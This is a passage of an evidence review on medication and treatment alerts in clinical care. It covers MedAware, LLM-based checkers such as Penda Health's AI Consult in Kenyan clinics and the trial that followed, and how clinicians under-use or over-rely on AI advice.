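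Switching off an interaction alert for a whole hospital is riskier. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that drug knowledge varied between doctors and routine patient monitoring varied between departments. A surgeon might learn something from an alert that a heart specialist doesn't need. Some of the reasons doctors gave for suppressing alerts were also questionable on safety grounds.

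Machine learning can reduce the number of alerts further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a non-LLM system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

The last number probably refers to changes per alert. If it referred to the total, each MedAware alert would have been roughly 800 times as likely to change a prescription as an old alert, which is possible only if doctors acted on almost none of the old ones. If it is a rate per alert, the total number of changed prescriptions fell by about 92%. That could be a good result if most of the changes that no longer happened were unimportant, but a hospital would want to know which dangerous prescriptions no longer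 triggered an alert.

In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing rule-based software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of the alerts clinically valid.

There is less evidence for using an LLM as the filter. HELIOT searches clinical notes for drugs a patient has tolerated, but De Vito and colleagues have tested it only on invented cases. An LLM could find information that Masud and colleagues' method can't, such as a note that the patient took the drug at home without trouble. It could also misread a note and hide an important alert, and the clinician would have no way of noticing.

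### Sending the warning to the generator

A false warning is much less of a burden when it goes to the generator instead of a clinician. The generator can respond to all 116 warnings in the opening calculation within minutes, without alert fatigue. The LLM checker in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient. At a similar price per revision, responding to all 116 would cost around five dollars.

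False warnings can still do harm here, because the generator may replace a safe recommendation with a worse one. Suppose it fixes 15 of the 18 unsafe recommendations. If it also replaces more than 15 of the 98 wrongly flagged safe ones with bad ones, patients end up with more bad recommendations than before. With 99% specificity, the checker would wrongly flag only about 10 safe recommendations, so even if the generator made all of them bad, there would still be fewer bad recommendations than before.

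The right threshold therefore depends on how well the generator handles mistaken objections. The agents in Eminovic and colleagues' radiology study coped with many unnecessary blocks, but the safety gate in MDIA seemed to make answers worse when it ran on every task.

*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review, advises developers to send every alert to a clinician and never to change medicines automatically. Automatically revising a draft recommendation that nobody has acted on is compatible with this advice, because it doesn't change the patient's prescription. The clinician should still see the final recommendation and a short note of what changed. Otherwise a doctor might add naproxen back to the example patient's plan without knowing that the checker had rejected it.

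A hospital could return every flagged recommendation to the generator for revision and interrupt a clinician only if the checker also flags the new version. If revision resolved nine out of ten flags (an invented figure), the clinician would see about 12 warnings instead of 116. Some conflicts should go straight to the clinician, such as the one over the example patient's MRI, because rewriting the order can't make her pacemaker safe in the scanner.

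### An LLM checker in Nairobi clinics

The best evidence from everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's checker, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what the clinical officer entered in the record. Because humans wrote the plans, the results show how clinicians respond to an LLM checker, but not how well the checker catches another LLM's errors.

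*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before changing the plan or keeping it.

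Penda first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for missing details in the patient's history, so Penda changed the examples in the prompt to make the threshold more lenient.

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics. Penda gave about half of its clinicians, chosen at random, access to the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool.

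In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than those without it. These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The study counted much more than contraindicated drugs as errors, and a missing follow-up plan could be one.

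Doctors often disagreed about what counted as a treatment error, and agreement between two raters was only fair (a kappa of 0.22). This disagreement would make a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but it wouldn't create a false one.

Giving clinicians access to the alerts had little effect alone. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance (−3.0% to 11.1%). Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

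The main results therefore measure the tool and the coaching together. The comparison group got no coaching, and coaching may have improved care independently of the alerts.

Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

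A green rating from AI Consult did not rule out a treatment error. The doctors found one in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last treatment rating was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. In one safety report, a woman received a contraindicated medicine in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult hadn't suggested a safer alternative.

In three other safety reports, acting on the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm. One concerned an infant who died after the checker recommended oxygen. This happened early in the study, when red alerts weren't reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

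OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the visits. The raters didn't know which visits involved the tool, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their scores.

### The randomized trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial to test whether patients did better (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They call the tool in the earlier study "almost identical" to theirs. Both studies took place in the same network, used GPT-4o and shared several authors. The patients were different, since the trial began four days after the earlier study ended.

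| | First study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | About 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use it | Coaching and personal feedback | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
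| Main result | 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

The trial randomized clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating patients without the tool. Treatment failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as an inappropriate prescription, a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers called patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

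Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower. This may be because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If some clinics had sicker patients, the raw comparison would mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is too imprecise to show a benefit.

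The trial was large enough to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the real effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths might take more than 100,000 patients.

AI Consult made no clear difference to correct antibiotic use (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55) or wrong antimalarial prescriptions (0.76, 0.17 to 3.43), though both intervals are wide. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, however, experts were more likely to rate the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). The tool had no detectable effect on patients within two weeks.

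Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult a few weeks earlier in the first study, where clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering some red alerts. If clinicians in the comparison group kept those habits, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

The trial is also a weak test of contraindication checking. Most of its patients had infections or fevers, and only 1.5% were over 55. Compared with the 74-year-old woman on warfarin, young patients with short illnesses have fewer chronic diseases and regular medicines that could conflict with a new drug. A checker might help much more, or raise many more false alarms, on a hospital ward of older patients.

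### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs from the trial. It rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly safe and appropriate, for a total of 91.8%. It rated 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The 19.5% is the share of red alerts that clinicians fully followed, whereas the 20% from the first study is the share of all visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved.

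The panel judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 195 clinicians who fully followed the advice were wrong to do so, which is very unlikely, that leaves at least 521 unjustified decisions among the 805 cases where clinicians followed it partly or not at all. So at least 65% of these departures from the advice were mistakes in the panel's view, compared with 32% of the sampled overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

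Better alerts may explain part of the contrast, since an override is more likely to be a mistake when 92% of the advice is good than when most alerts are poor. The two panels also judged different things, since a red alert in Kenya could concern a missing vital sign or a doubtful diagnosis as well as a drug.

High-quality advice is therefore not enough to make clinicians act. The trial included no incentives, coaching or enforcement, which the first study suggests make a large difference.

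### Doctors who ask an AI for advice

The randomized study in NOHARM instead tested letting doctors consult an LLM while writing a plan. Each of the 101 generalist doctors completed six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Wu and colleagues scored the 606 plans the same way as the LLMs' answers.

Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with ordinary references, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Some never opened the chat. Those who opened it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages wasn't associated with a higher score.

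Wu and colleagues compared doctors' chats with GPT-5.4 to their finished plans for 222 cases and found that the doctors had left out many appropriate recommendations. If the doctors had added everything the LLM suggested, including its mistakes, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the LLM's advice from the chats alone. The doctors had evidently contributed good ideas that the LLM lacked.

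In this case, clinicians under-used advice rather than warnings. Dismissing an alert about a dangerous drug is harder to excuse than leaving out a suggested follow-up test, which the doctor may have judged unnecessary. The two may share a cause, though, because acting on either advice or a warning means stopping to change a plan that already seems good enough.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

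Under-use means rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. The example patient may bleed if her doctor dismisses a correct warning about naproxen. She may lose the use of her legs if a checker wrongly flags the MRI as contraindicated because of her pacemaker and her doctor cancels it without asking a specialist.

The evidence that clinicians under-use warnings and advice is stronger, at least in working clinics. It includes the red alerts in Kenya, the inappropriate overrides in the Harvard practices and the good advice missing from the NOHARM doctors' plans.

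The evidence for over-reliance comes mostly from small tests. In Ong and colleagues' study, pharmacists handled dosing errors less accurately when they could see the LLM's output. In Liu and colleagues' study, junior pharmacists accepted a third of the LLM's false alarms. The clinician who graded the NHS medication reviews also seemed to drift towards the model's verdicts. Wu and colleagues warn that doctors may stop looking for errors as LLMs become more accurate. This is plausible, but their study didn't measure it.

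Clinicians may also rely too much on the absence of a warning. If a clinical officer takes AI Consult's green tick as approval of the treatment, the treatment errors found in one in three green visits become harder to catch. Neither Kenyan study tested whether clinicians checked their work less carefully after seeing a green tick.

Agweyu and colleagues point out that long-term use might weaken clinicians' own skills. The first Kenyan study offers some evidence against this. The share of visits in which the first check of any section came up red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned what the checker would flag. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted without the tool, and clinicians could learn to avoid red results without getting better at treating patients.

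Coaching clinicians to clear red alerts, as Penda did, should reduce under-use, but it also pressures them to follow the roughly 4% of alerts whose advice is unsafe or inappropriate. A target for unresolved alerts would reward clinicians for following every alert. It would be better to review a sample of alerts and give clinicians credit for overriding the bad ones.

Override rates don't show whether clinicians rely too much on the warnings, because following a wrong warning isn't recorded as an override. A hospital could test for this in simulation by mixing wrong warnings with correct ones and counting how often clinicians follow each kind.
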